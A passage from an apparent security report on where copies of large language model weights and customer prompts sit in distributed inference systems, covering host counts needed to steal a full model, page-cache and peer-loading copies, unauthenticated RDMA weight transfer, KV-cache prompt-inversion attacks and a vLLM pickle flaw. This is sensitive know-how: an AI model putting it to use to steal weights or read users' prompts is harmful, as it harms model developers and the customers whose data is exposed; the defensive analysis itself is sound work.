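| Share of all parameters on one GPU | 6% | 3.3% |
| Share of all parameters in one host | up to 30% | up to 8.6% |
| Hosts needed for a complete set | 4 | 16 to 18 |

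An intruder who could reach only decode hosts would need at least sixteen of them to collect the 256 experts in each layer. In the prefill pool, four hosts are enough. No host in either pool holds more than 72 of a layer's experts, so any three hosts hold at most 216, and four is the minimum for the whole service even if the intruder mixes hosts from both pools. Spreading decode over more machines wouldn't change that minimum, because it depends only on the prefill pool, where each host holds more experts.

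In DeepSeek's earlier layout, described in its December 2024 technical report, the smallest decode instance had 40 hosts and 320 GPUs, with one expert on each GPU. An intruder in the decode pool would have needed at least 32 hosts to collect a complete set of weights. Prefill already used four-host instances, with nine routed experts per GPU. When DeepSeek went from 40 decode hosts to 18, the number of experts in each decode host roughly doubled, but the smallest complete set for the service stayed at four hosts.

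The total size of the stored weights is a misleading measure of how many copies of the model these instances hold. Each decode GPU holds about 22 billion parameters, 17 billion of which are the same on every GPU. Together, the 144 GPUs store nearly five times as many parameters as the model has, but hold only one complete set of routed experts, plus the 32 spares per layer.

The number of copies also depends on the ratio of input to output tokens. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* gives DeepSeek's published speeds as up to 9,213 input tokens per second for each prefill GPU, including tokens already in a cache, and 1,850 output tokens per second for each decode GPU. That is about 295,000 tokens per second for a prefill instance, which holds one copy on four hosts, and 266,000 for a decode instance, which holds one copy on eighteen. If customers sent and received equal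 numbers of tokens, one instance of each would be roughly in balance, with two copies on 22 hosts. If they sent four times as many tokens as they received, one decode instance would need four prefill instances, which makes five copies on 34 hosts.

According to Atlas Cloud, the service used 278 hosts at its peak but about 227 on average, because DeepSeek released machines at night for research and training. If all 278 belonged to instances of the two published sizes, there were between 17 and 66 complete copies of the weights, divided between V3 and R1. The range is wide because the number of prefill hosts can't be worked out from the total.

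### Which pool is more concentrated?

DeepSeek's layout split the model across fewer GPUs for prefill than for decode, and there are general reasons for this. *Together with SGLang* notes that spreading prefill over several hosts can delay the first token of the answer. Decode benefits from more GPUs because it has to keep the KV cache of every active request in memory. An example in NVIDIA's documentation also uses more GPUs per copy of the model for decode than for prefill.

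Decode can also be the more concentrated pool. LMSYS's 2026 report describes layouts for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on hosts with eight H20 GPUs each. Prefill uses a pipeline across two hosts for shorter prompts and four for long ones. Decode uses two hosts when speed matters most and four to handle many long requests at once. If an operator combined the four-host prefill layout with the two-host decode layout, an intruder would need two decode hosts to get the full weights, rather than four prefill hosts.

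An operator who ran one instance of each of these four layouts would have twelve hosts and four complete copies of the weights. Separating prefill from decode makes it easier to tailor layouts to different kinds of request, and each additional layout needs at least one more copy.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro also fits on one host with the larger, 141 GB version of the H20. LMSYS measured faster generation on this single host than on two, but the host had room for only one request at a time with a million-token context. The developers therefore kept it as a speed reference and recommended two hosts for service. An operator with shorter requests might choose the single host, and the smallest set of hosts holding all the weights would then be one.

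### Attention and experts on separate machines

Some designs also divide the model within each layer. One group of machines holds the attention weights and another holds the feed-forward blocks or experts, and the hidden state travels between them in every layer. MegaScale-Infer, which ByteDance researchers described in 2025, has run this design on real hardware.

This arrangement does change which weights each machine holds. In a model with DeepSeek-V3's proportions, the attention machines would hold at most about 2.5% of the parameters and the expert machines nearly all the rest, so neither group could run the model alone. The routed experts need about 654 GB at one byte per parameter, slightly more than a host with eight 80 GB GPUs can hold, so a complete copy of the weights would take two expert hosts and at least one attention host. The expert GPUs would also no longer need copies of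 the attention weights, so fewer GPUs would hold them.

The benefit disappears if only the decode pool works this way, because an intruder could then take the complete model from the prefill pool.

### Different hardware for each phase

Since the phases have different bottlenecks, operators can choose different processors for them. The deployment that LMSYS describes uses the 96 GB version of NVIDIA's H20 for prefill and the 141 GB version for decode. Park and colleagues went further and combined makers, using NVIDIA A100 GPUs for prefill and Tenstorrent p150a boards for decode. Theirs was a study on commercially available hardware, not a public service. The combination performed within 8% of a GPU-only system and did up to twice as much work for the money, so operators may have a reason to adopt it.

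If the prefill and decode pools use hardware from different makers, each pool still needs a complete copy of the model, and each has its own drivers and firmware. A flaw in one maker's driver would not expose every host, which limits how many machines an intruder could take over at once. This helps little against theft of the weights, because the intruder needs only one copy and can attack whichever pool is easier to enter. A serious flaw in either maker's software could therefore be enough to steal the model.

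### Prefill in another data centre

An operator could also place the two pools at different sites, for example to use spare GPUs elsewhere. Cunningham mentions one such proposal, CROSS-SEC, which would send the KV cache over a wide-area network while prefill is still running. The main obstacle is the cache's size. Luo and colleagues found that even between servers rented from one cloud provider, with a 25-gigabit connection, sending the cache for 48,000 tokens took 6.5 times as long as computing it.

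If the operator previously had the model at only one site, this design puts a complete copy at a second site, with its own administrators and physical security. But an operator that already serves customers from both sites has complete copies at each, so assigning prefill to one and decode to the other adds no new holders.

Cunningham's own system divides a model between sites by layer instead of by phase. With a 32-layer model, a GPU on the customer's premises runs the first two layers and the last two, and a cloud GPU runs the 28 in between, so neither site has the whole model. Every pass has to cross the network and return, which slows generation. With a round trip of about 80 milliseconds, the system generated around nine tokens per second. Cunningham designed it to keep the customer's text away from the cloud provider, and tested it on models whose weights are public.

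## Where else do copies of the weights appear?

The counts so far cover weights in GPU memory while an instance is in service. Loading a shard from a file into GPU memory can leave copies elsewhere on the host. Operators also make extra copies, mostly to start or replace an instance quickly. A host whose GPUs hold half a model can therefore have the whole model on disk or in host memory.

### From the checkpoint to the GPU

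Operators store a model as a checkpoint, a set of files that together contain all the weights. The files may be on each host's own disk or, as in NVIDIA's *Model Caching*, on a shared volume that many workers can open.

When a worker reads a file in the ordinary way, the operating system puts the data in the page cache, an area of host memory for recently read files. The worker takes a weight matrix from there, cuts out its slice and copies the slice to its GPU. According to vLLM (2026), before the final copy the worker also joins the query, key and value matrices, rearranges the numbers if necessary, puts its slice in a temporary buffer and may compress it. These intermediate copies are readable, but each covers a small part of the model and is needed only during loading.

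The page cache can hold far more, and for longer. Disk encryption doesn't protect it, because the operating system decrypts the data as it reads. The page cache contains encrypted weights only if the serving program decrypts them itself.

Confidential computing adds a step to loading the weights. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) explains that the GPU can't read a confidential virtual machine's private memory directly, so data reaches the GPU in encrypted form through shared buffers. Those buffers don't hold plaintext weights, but the virtual machine's own memory still does while it loads them.

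### Workers that read more than they keep

How much a worker reads depends on the loading method. By default, vLLM maps the checkpoint files into memory and reads parts of them on demand. With tensor parallelism, a worker that keeps one-sixteenth of each large matrix can still end up reading the whole matrix. vLLM's *feat: lazy TP weight loading via SafetensorsSlice*, a change to the loading code, reports that each worker had been reading the full matrix from disk and discarding all but its slice. The change makes the worker read only its slice.

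Workers read less unneeded data under expert parallelism because the default loading method skips other GPUs' experts before reading them. Experts account for about 85–90% of the bytes in a mixture-of-experts model, according to vLLM. The "eager" method, which vLLM recommends for network storage, doesn't skip them. In vLLM's code, an eager worker reads each file in full into its own memory before dropping the experts it doesn't need.

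vLLM can also fill the page cache deliberately. If the checkpoint is on one of two common kinds of network storage (NFS or Lustre) and would take up no more than 90% of the available host memory, the workers divide the files among themselves and read them into the cache in advance. On an instance with two hosts, each host prefetches about half the files, but its workers then go through all of them to load their shards.

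An operator can avoid the excess by splitting the checkpoint into shards before saving it, so that each worker reads only its own. This keeps the complete model off a host only if the operator also denies that host access to the other shards.

In at least one case, each worker using SGLang's loader appears to read only roughly its own share of the checkpoint. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) reports a test of Ling-2.6-1T, a model of about one terabyte, in which each of eight workers read about 120 GB. All eight were on one host, so that host still read the whole checkpoint.

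A host can have access to a whole model even when its GPUs hold only part of it. NVIDIA's *Fast Model Weight Loading* describes a deployment of Kimi-K2.7-Code, which has a 554 GiB checkpoint (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte), with tensor parallelism on sixteen GPUs in two hosts. Each GPU kept 36.96 GiB, so each host had about 296 GiB in GPU memory, a little over half the model. An intruder who could read only GPU memory would need access to both hosts to get the whole model. But the checkpoint was on the workers' shared volume, so an administrator of either host could read the whole model from there. If the workers read complete matrices and the host had enough free memory, its page cache could also contain the whole model.

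An intruder in a single worker may also be able to read the other workers' shards from the checkpoint. The worker had to open the checkpoint files when it started, and code running inside it can open them again unless the operator has removed its access.

### How long the page cache keeps them

Linux keeps cached file data until it needs the memory for something else, someone clears the cache, or the host restarts. The eight-GPU server that Yin and Wang tested has 3,072 GB of host memory, about five times the size of the Kimi checkpoint. On such a machine, the cached weights could remain for as long as the host stays up.

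Operators often want copies of the weights to remain in the page cache. AWS's *Checkpoint Loading Framework Capability* favors the page cache over having each serving program allocate shared memory for the full checkpoint, because several programs can share one cached copy without managing it.

Reading weights directly from storage into the GPU avoids host memory, but serving software doesn't always do this for split models. One of vLLM's optional loaders supports direct reads but turns them off when an instance has more than one GPU, to avoid side effects on the other GPUs. vLLM also has an "npcache" option that converts the checkpoint to a different file format and saves this copy to disk, where it stays until someone deletes it.

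### Weights kept in host memory

Some operators use offloading, which keeps weights in host memory throughout serving because the GPU has no room for them. The software copies each part of the weights to the GPU when the computation needs it.

Host memory can hold a complete copy of the weights even when each GPU holds very little of the model. vLLM's *Distributed Layerwise Offload* (2026) describes this for diffusion models, which generate images and video. With four GPUs that each process different requests, the older method kept only two layers on each GPU but a full 124 GB model in host memory for every worker, or 496 GB in total. The newer method divides a single copy among the workers, which fetch missing pieces from one another, so a host with all four workers still holds the complete model. For language models, vLLM's `cpu_offload_gb` setting moves a chosen amount of each GPU's weights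 to host memory, and its default is zero.

### Copies for fast restarts

Restarting a large model is slow because the workers have to read their weights again. In the test of Ling-2.6-1T, a restart took 8.8 minutes, nearly 94% of it spent loading weights. LMSYS describes a remedy, the Weight Cache Daemon, which is a background process on each GPU that loads the worker's shard into GPU memory and keeps it there. When the serving program restarts, it gets handles from the daemon and maps the same memory, so loading takes less than a second. vLLM has a similar option.

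The daemon adds a process with access to each shard but doesn't store a second copy of the weights. If an operator stops the serving program but leaves the daemon running, the complete model stays in GPU memory, which is freed only when both have exited. Programs get the handles through a local socket, a channel between processes on one host. LMSYS describes a check that compares the model, layout and software versions to prevent wrong output, not to determine whether a program is allowed to access the weights. LMSYS lists security hardening as future work.

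A warm spare is an instance that has loaded the model and is kept ready in case another fails. Traditionally it needs its own GPUs, so having one spare for one active instance doubles the number of complete copies. A diagram of the machines answering requests might omit the spare. With the daemon, the spare can share the active instance's GPUs and weights. It can then take over in under a second if the serving program crashes, but not if the GPUs or the host fail, so protection against hardware failure still requires a complete copy on separate hardware.

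### Spare experts and draft models

vLLM has no redundant experts by default. Adding them can reduce the number of hosts an intruder needs to collect all the weights, though it doesn't create another complete copy of the model. In DeepSeek's decode instance, for example, they may have lowered that number from eighteen to sixteen.

Ordinary expert parallelism sends tokens to the GPUs that store the relevant experts. *DWDP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system for NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, in which each GPU stores only some of the experts, processes its own requests, and fetches temporary copies of missing experts from other GPUs on demand. An intruder in one worker could probably collect the whole model over many requests.

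A separate draft model is a complete model, but it is smaller and weaker than the main one, so stealing it doesn't give a thief the main model. Some developers train extra prediction layers instead. DeepSeek-V3 has one such layer, which predicts one token further ahead and can be left out by operators. The layer's 256 experts contain about 11 billion parameters, less than 2% of the main model's size. The layer also relies on the main model's hidden states, so it is of little use without that model.

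### Loading from a running instance

A new instance can also copy its weights from one that is already serving. SGLang does this with Tensor R-Fork, which LMSYS's *Let Tensors Fly* (2025) describes. Each new worker copies its shard from the worker in the same position in the running instance.

In the method that disturbs the running instance least, each of that instance's workers registers the GPU memory holding its weights with the network card at startup. The new instance sends the running one a web request and receives the memory addresses and remote-access keys. The new instance's network cards then read the weights directly from the running instance's GPUs by RDMA, with no further work by the running workers. In an older method, the running workers send the weights themselves, which slows the answers they are generating.

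R-Fork cut the loading time for DeepSeek-R1 from minutes to seconds and removed the need for about 600 GB of storage on the new host's disk or in its memory. Peer loading can therefore reduce the number of copies in a data centre while making the remaining ones easier to reach.

With NVIDIA's *ModelExpress*, the first worker loads the weights from storage, and later workers look for a compatible instance to copy them from. Once a new instance has its weights, it can serve as a source for others. The service that matches instances with sources keeps a directory of the machines that hold weights, but never handles the weights itself. In NVIDIA's test, an instance received the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose checkpoint is 806 GiB, in under ten seconds. If no suitable peer is available, the software loads from storage, which may again put weights in host memory.

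To use R-Fork's RDMA method, a machine must be able to send requests to the source's web port and reach its network cards over the high-speed network. It also needs the keys, which the source supplies on request. The sequence LMSYS describes doesn't check who is asking, although an operator can restrict the port with a firewall or an access key. ModelExpress compares identifiers computed from the model and its settings, which ensures that the copied weights will work but doesn't check whether the requester is allowed to have them.

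Without such restrictions, an intruder on a machine that has no weights could copy a complete model from machines they had not broken into. The number of hosts they had to take over would then no longer equal the size of the smallest complete set. How far the network's permissions prevent this is a separate question.

Developers use similar transfers when they train a model by reinforcement learning, which alternates between generating answers and adjusting the weights. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sends new weights directly from the training GPUs to the GPUs that generate answers, and updates a trillion-parameter model in 1.3 seconds. The training machines therefore also hold the same weights. Here the sender writes into the receiver's memory, so an intruder with a write-only key could alter the weights but not read them.

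The table lists these copies and what an operator can change to avoid each one.

| Copy and location | How much of the model | How long it lasts | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint on a local disk or shared volume | all, unless each host can open only its own pieces | until someone deletes it or removes access | loading from a peer or streaming from remote storage, with no local files |
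| Page cache in host memory | up to all | until Linux reuses the memory, someone clears the cache, or the host restarts | direct reads from storage to GPU; pre-cut shards reduce it to the host's own part |
| Workers' loading buffers in host memory | one or a few files or matrices at a time | during loading | direct reads from storage to GPU |
| Converted checkpoint on disk | all | until someone deletes it | any vLLM load format other than "npcache", then deleting the files |
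| Offloaded weights in host memory | part of each shard, or all | while the instance runs | `cpu_offload_gb` at zero, the default for language models in vLLM |
| Weight Cache Daemon in GPU memory | one shard per GPU, shared with the serving program | until the daemon and all programs using the weights exit | SGLang's weight cache mode set to "off", the default |
| Warm spare on its own GPUs | all | while the spare waits | shutting it down, or sharing the active instance's weights |
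| Redundant experts in GPU memory | a few experts per layer | until the load balancer replaces them or the instance stops | `num_redundant_experts` at zero, the default in vLLM |
| Draft model or extra prediction layer in GPU memory | a separate small model, or one additional layer | while the instance runs | turning off speculative decoding |
| New instance loaded from a peer | all | while the instance runs | not starting the instance; ordinary loading removes only the remote access to the source |

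## What travels between the machines, and what does it reveal?

While generating text, the machines that serve a model send each other activations and KV caches computed from customers' prompts. Weights cross the network mainly when an instance loads or when the operator rearranges or updates the model. Someone who recorded all the traffic during generation would therefore capture no weights, unless the GPUs fetch experts from one another on demand.

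### Three kinds of traffic

In the 80-layer model with 70 billion parameters, each tensor-parallel all-reduce produces a result of 16,384 bytes per token, at two bytes for each of the 8,192 numbers in the hidden state. The 160 all-reduces for one token therefore produce about 2.6 MB. If eight GPUs use a ring all-reduce, a common method in which each GPU passes pieces of the sum to its neighbour, each GPU sends 1.75 times that amount, or about 4.6 MB per token.

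Expert parallelism takes several exchanges. In the software that Licker and colleagues describe, the GPUs first exchange counts of the tokens going to each expert, so that every receiver can work out where in its memory to put them. They then send the tokens' hidden states. The experts' results come back separately to the GPU that sent the token, which computes their weighted average. DeepSeek-V3 has 7,168 numbers in each hidden state and uses eight experts per token in each of 58 layers. If all eight are on other GPUs and each number takes two bytes, one token causes about 6.7 MB of traffic in each direction.

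For a model with 80 layers, eight key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, the size per token of the KV cache sent from prefill to decode is:

2 (key and value) × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

A prompt of 10,000 tokens therefore has a cache of about 3.3 GB. *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (Ding, Nishant and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figures for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

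| Traffic | Contents | Amount per token | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | partial and complete sums of hidden states | 2.6 MB of results | every token, twice per layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | hidden state | 16 KB at each boundary | every token |
| Expert parallelism (DeepSeek-V3) | hidden states and experts' results | up to 13.3 MB | every token, in each expert layer |
| KV transfer | keys and values for all layers | 0.33 MB | once for each prompt token |

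The KV cache for a token is an eighth of the size of the tensor-parallel results for the same token. But the cache is often more exposed, because it crosses the network between the prefill and decode pools, while operators usually keep tensor parallelism inside a host or rack.

The caches are also large compared with the model. The weights take up 140 GB, about as much as the caches for 43 prompts of 10,000 tokens each. A busy decode host could receive that much data in a minute, so an operator monitoring transfers between the pools couldn't recognise a copy of the weights by size alone.

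### A KV transfer, step by step

Licker and colleagues built their transfer software at Perplexity, an AI search company, and use it in production. Before any request arrives, each worker registers the memory for its KV cache with its network cards, much as R-Fork does for weights. Another machine with the address and remote key can then write to that memory by RDMA, without involving the receiving machine's processor. A transfer goes as follows:

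1. A scheduler picks a prefill worker and a decode worker, and forwards the request to the decode worker.
2. The decode worker reserves pages of memory for the cache. It sends the request on to the prefill worker, along with the numbers of those pages.
3. The prefill worker processes the prompt. Each time it finishes the attention step of a layer, its network cards write that layer's keys and values into the reserved pages.
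4. At the end of the prompt, it writes any other data that the decode worker needs. For speculative decoding, this can include the last token's hidden state and its logits, the scores from which the software picks the next token.
5. The decode worker knows how many writes to expect. Each write carries a small number that increases a counter on the receiving side, and decoding starts when the count is complete.

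Sending the cache layer by layer hides nearly all of the transfer time. With a 128,000-token prompt for Qwen3-235B, moving one layer's keys and values for a chunk of the prompt took 1.6 milliseconds, while computing them took about 35.

If a customer cancels a request, the decode worker can't reuse the pages until the prefill worker confirms that it has stopped writing. Otherwise, a late write would overwrite another customer's cache, because the decode worker's software doesn't approve each write as it arrives. For the same reason, a remote key could be valuable to an intruder.

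Other systems order the steps differently. In NVIDIA's Dynamo, when vLLM runs the model, prefill finishes first and returns memory block IDs and connection details for the prefill worker, which the decode worker uses to fetch the cache. With SGLang, prefill runs in the background while the decode worker sets up the transfer. In both cases, the cache goes directly from one GPU's memory to the other's.

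The decode worker can also read the cache from memory that both machines share. Ding and colleagues describe systems based on CXL, a hardware standard that lets several hosts use one memory device much as they use their own memory. The prefill GPU writes the cache to this device once, and any connected decode worker can read it without a further network transfer.

To transfer the cache, either the prefill worker needs permission to write to the decode worker's memory, or the decode worker needs permission to read the prefill worker's. Neither permission has to cover the weights, because the operator can register only the memory that holds the cache.

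Older systems transfer the cache through host memory. The prefill host's processor copies it from the GPU to a buffer there, the network carries it to a buffer in the decode host's memory, and that host's processor copies it to the GPU. Park and colleagues found that this route took 1.83 times as long as a direct transfer between GPUs for 20 MB, and 5.25 times as long for 2.5 GB. This route also leaves customers' data in the host memory of both machines, where an intruder could read it without access to a GPU.

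### Machines that hold caches but no weights

Operators often keep a KV cache after answering a request, because the customer may continue the conversation or another prompt may begin with the same text. Ding and colleagues found that, for a 405-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, loading the cache from host memory was up to 100 times faster than recomputing it. Loading it from a solid-state drive was at most 9.7 times faster than recomputing, and for a much smaller model with short prompts, loading from the drive was slower.

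Dynamo, vLLM and SGLang can all move caches from GPU memory to host memory, then to local drives, and finally to network storage. The first three are usually on the GPU hosts, which have weights anyway. Network storage is different. A storage server that keeps only KV caches has no part of the model, but it may have text from thousands of customers. (If the same server also stores an unencrypted checkpoint, it has the whole model.)

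Shared memory pools can also hold caches, but they don't need the weights because they don't run the model. Ding and colleagues cite Beluga, a system in which 16 hosts share 8 terabytes over CXL. Their own design, for the chip company Marvell, would give 16 hosts 32 terabytes, although they evaluated it only by emulation and simulation. At 328 kilobytes per token, a pool of that size could hold the caches of about 9,800 conversations of 10,000 tokens each.

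A cache pool therefore doesn't increase the number of machines holding plaintext weights, but every host connected to it may have access to far more customer data than its own GPUs are processing. According to *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025), serving systems almost always store and send KV caches unencrypted, because encrypting so much data would slow responses too much.

### Recovering the prompt

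An intruder who obtains a KV cache or hidden states has to turn the numbers back into text to find out what a customer wrote. Researchers have done this almost perfectly with small open models whose weights they had.

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts from hidden states in *Hidden No More*. Their attack works because a language model reads from left to right, so the hidden state at the third position depends only on the first three tokens. An attacker with the weights can run every possible first token through the model, keep the one whose hidden state is closest to the stolen one, then do the same for the second token, and so on. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 50-token prompt requires at most 6.4 million trials, whereas testing every possible prompt would take 128,000⁵⁰.

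An earlier version of the study, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), gives detailed results for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. By testing likely tokens first, the researchers reduced the search to about 100 trials per token, or about two minutes for a 50-token prompt. They tried 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens at each of six layers and recovered every Gemma prompt exactly, along with 99.7% to 100% of the Llama prompts, depending on the layer. A few tests with more than 200 tokens gave similar results. Shuffling the hidden states did little to prevent the attack. Even when the researchers shuffled both the tokens and the numbers within each token's hidden state, they recovered at least 97.6% of the prompts.

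*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such results, arguing that different prompts lead to different hidden states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a study of GPT-2, explains that each set of hidden states then has exactly one correct prompt, and that the difficulty is finding it efficiently. The theory doesn't establish that the differences are large enough to survive rounding on real GPUs, but the experiments by Thomas and colleagues suggest they are, at least for the two models tested.

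Sending internal states from a deeper layer doesn't seem to protect the prompt much either. Dong, Meng and colleagues, in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, developed four attacks on internal states that many had considered impossible to reverse. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), an overview of how companies serve these models, mentions an attack that recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of Llama-3. The attack scored 86.88 out of 100 on a measure of matching tokens, so it got a fair number wrong, but a reader could probably have understood most of the prompt.

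Luo, Shao and colleagues applied the same kind of search to KV caches, using 1,000 real conversations and seven models with one to eight billion parameters. An attacker needs the cache of only one layer. The table shows how closely the recovered text matched the original in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. In these tests, the attacker first calibrated the search using prompts whose caches were known.

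| Weights the attacker had | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those of the model under attack (five models) | 1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Those of the base model, when attacking a fine-tuned version | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| Those of a separately trained model | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Without calibration, the scores for the first five models ranged from 0.45 to 0.92. The researchers also tried loading a stolen cache into the model and asking it to repeat the previous content. This was quicker but needed the cache of every layer, and the average score was only 0.58.

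The last row of the table matters most for companies that keep their weights secret. An intruder who copied caches from a storage server would learn little from them with this method without also having the weights of the model or a closely related one. If the intruder later stole the weights, all the caches copied earlier could become readable. If the model's weights were public, the caches would be readable immediately.

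An intruder inside a tensor-parallel worker doesn't need a recovery attack to read the prompt. Each worker receives the prompt's token numbers so it can look up the list of numbers that represents each token at the start of the model. The intruder can turn the token numbers back into text with the model's vocabulary. Recovery attacks are therefore mainly a concern for storage, shared memory, the network and machines that run only the later layers.

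Some attacks need neither a cache nor a hidden state. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, used only the experts chosen for each token. They trained a model on 100 million tokens to guess the text from these choices, and it recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. Adding noise made the guesses less accurate but did not prevent the attack. An eavesdropper on the network would usually see less, because a GPU may hold several experts and receives tokens from many customers together. But the result suggests that hiding the contents of expert traffic may not be enough if the destinations remain visible.

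An attacker may also want less than the full prompt. In *Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations*, Lyu, Cao and colleagues inferred users' personal attributes from hidden states without first collecting examples of people with known attributes. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) considers participants who run some of a model's layers for others. The weakest attacker in that study can send the model only a limited number of queries and has no additional data.

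The way a model is split could in principle protect the prompt. Thomas and colleagues propose Cascade, a system that divides a prompt's tokens among several parties so that none sees all of them. They report that it resists both their own attack and earlier ones. Tensor and pipeline parallelism don't divide a request's tokens in this way.

### Could the traffic reveal the weights?

A weight matrix W turns inputs X into outputs Y = XW. An observer who sees enough inputs and the corresponding outputs can calculate W. Suppose a tiny layer has two unknown weights, a and b. The input (1, 2) gives 4, and the input (3, 1) gives 7:

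1·a + 2·b = 4

3·a + 1·b = 7

The only solution is a = 2 and b = 1. A matrix with 8,192 rows requires 8,192 inputs, none of which is a combination of the others. One prompt of 10,000 tokens could supply that many. Since GPUs round their results, the observer would use least squares, which finds the weights with the smallest total squared error:

W ≈ (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

If some of the inputs are nearly linear combinations of others, small rounding errors can become large errors in the recovered weights. More traffic would help with this, but the main obstacle is that the traffic rarely contains both the input and the output of a single matrix multiplication.

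Under tensor parallelism, the feed-forward block's output is f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂ + …, with one term for each GPU. An observer of the links could see X and the final sum. To find B₁ by least squares, the observer would also need f(XA₁), and to find A₁ they would need XA₁, but neither leaves the first GPU. Because f is not linear, the observer also can't treat A₁ and B₁ as one large matrix.

The addition is a further complication because it mixes the results of all the GPUs, but it doesn't hide everything. At the start of a ring all-reduce, each GPU sends one piece of its own result before the other GPUs' results are added to it. With eight GPUs, an observer of one link would therefore see an eighth of the columns of the sending GPU's unmixed output, but would still lack the inputs to B₁.

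Expert traffic reveals more to an observer. In Licker and colleagues' software, each expert's result returns to the sender before the results are averaged, so a token's hidden state and one expert's response to it both cross the network. Simple least squares can't recover the expert's matrices because there is a nonlinear function between them. An observer could instead train a new block to produce the same outputs from the same inputs, but it might behave like the original without having the same weights. DeepSeek-V3 has nearly 15,000 such experts, so copying the model this way would be a large training project, and the observer would still need to find the attention weights.

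KV traffic has the opposite problem, because it contains the outputs of the key and value matrices but not their inputs. An observer who could also see the hidden states, for example because tensor parallelism crosses the same network, could in principle estimate the matrices by least squares. The observer could compute the normalised inputs except for a set of fixed weights, which would become part of the estimated matrices. Many models also rotate each key by an amount that depends on its position, but the formula is known, so the observer could undo the rotation.

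Recovering all 160 key and value matrices would yield only about 1.9% of the model's 70 billion weights. Each matrix has 8,192 × 1,024 weights, so together they contain about 1.3 billion.

An observer may also be able to recover the model's output matrix if the prefill worker sends both the last token's hidden state and its logits in the fourth step of the transfer. The logits are the product of the final hidden state and the output matrix. If the transferred hidden state is the final one, the observer would get one matching input and output from each request, and would need at least 8,192 requests to work out the matrix. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the matrix has about a billion weights, or 1.5% of the model.

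These conclusions come from algebra, not from demonstrated attacks on serving traffic. Two studies show that the underlying method can work when both sides of a linear relationship are known. *CacheBridge* (Qu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 500 texts through two related models and used a form of least squares to find matrices that convert one model's KV cache into the other's. After a further correction, the second model kept about 98% of its usual performance on chat and reasoning tasks. These matrices are not the weights of either model. Luo, Shao and colleagues analysed a proposed defence that multiplies the KV cache by two secret matrices. They showed mathematically that an attacker who could choose prompts and see the resulting caches could calculate both matrices, up to a scale factor. That attacker would know the cache before and after the multiplication, whereas someone watching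 a link between GPUs usually sees only one side.

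## Can an intruder in one worker reach the others?

Someone who only listens to the links between machines gets activations and KV caches, but hardly any weights. An intruder who controls a worker can also send messages that the other workers expect and act on. The question is whether an intruder who has taken over one of the two hosts serving the 405-billion-parameter model can use those messages to get the other half of the weights.

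### Why workers trust each other

The workers of an instance rely on each other from startup. vLLM connects them with torch.distributed, part of PyTorch. Each worker contacts a directory service, the TCPStore, and joins a communication group. The members then take part in the same all-reduces and exchange control messages about which requests to run. Some also let the others access part of their memory.

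No worker checks what another contributes to an all-reduce. In the earlier example, GPU 2's partial result was (12, −3). If GPU 2 sent (0, 0) instead, both GPUs would continue with a wrong hidden state. An intruder in one worker can therefore corrupt the whole instance's answers without exploiting a software flaw. Getting the other shards is harder, because the workers' code never puts weights into an all-reduce.

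vLLM's *Security* documentation page warns that all communication between hosts is "insecure by default", including KV transfers and tensor-parallel traffic. PyTorch sends messages unencrypted, accepts connections from anywhere and, for speed, has no authorisation step. Its TCPStore listens by default on all the host's network interfaces, even when the instance uses only one host. An older edition of the page gave the same warning, and the newest adds that operators who need encryption on these links must provide it outside vLLM.

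In some deployments, an intruder in one worker can reach the others without exploiting a flaw. Operators can use Ray, a system for running Python programs on many machines, to start vLLM's workers on several hosts. Anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster can run code on any machine in it, so vLLM treats the cluster as a single trust domain.

Workers may also have credentials they don't need. In one multi-host mode, vLLM gives workers copies of nearly all the environment variables from the process that starts them. These can include cloud storage keys. If such a key opens the storage that holds the checkpoint, an intruder in one worker can download the whole model without reaching the others. Operators can list variables that vLLM should not copy.

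Small clusters can be even more open. NVIDIA's *High-throughput serving for 30+ models, with continuous batching and an OpenAI-compatible API* explains how to run vLLM on linked DGX Spark desktop computers. Its manual setup includes passwordless SSH, so an intruder with the right account on one machine could probably log in to the other. Users following the guide also download the model to every machine, so the intruder wouldn't need the second login to get the weights.

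### Messages that can run code

Most of the published flaws involve pickle, Python's built-in format for sending objects between programs. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, explains that a pickle file contains both data and instructions for rebuilding an object. Python executes those instructions when it reads the file, so a worker that reads pickled messages from the network lets the sender run code inside it.

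In vLLM's old V0 engine, the primary host of a tensor-parallel instance sent pickled messages to the secondary hosts through ZeroMQ, a messaging library. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, an intruder on the primary host could use this channel to take over the secondary hosts. Someone elsewhere on the local network could also take them over by redirecting their traffic to another machine. If V0 had served the 405-billion-parameter model with tensor parallelism across two hosts, control of the primary host could have given an intruder access to all 810 GB of weights.

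The maintainers chose not to fix this flaw because V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0, a fix would have required extensive changes, and they didn't expect many operators to use tensor parallelism across hosts. They recommended a secure network instead. The newer V1 engine doesn't have the flaw, and OSV marks version 0.10.0 as fixed.

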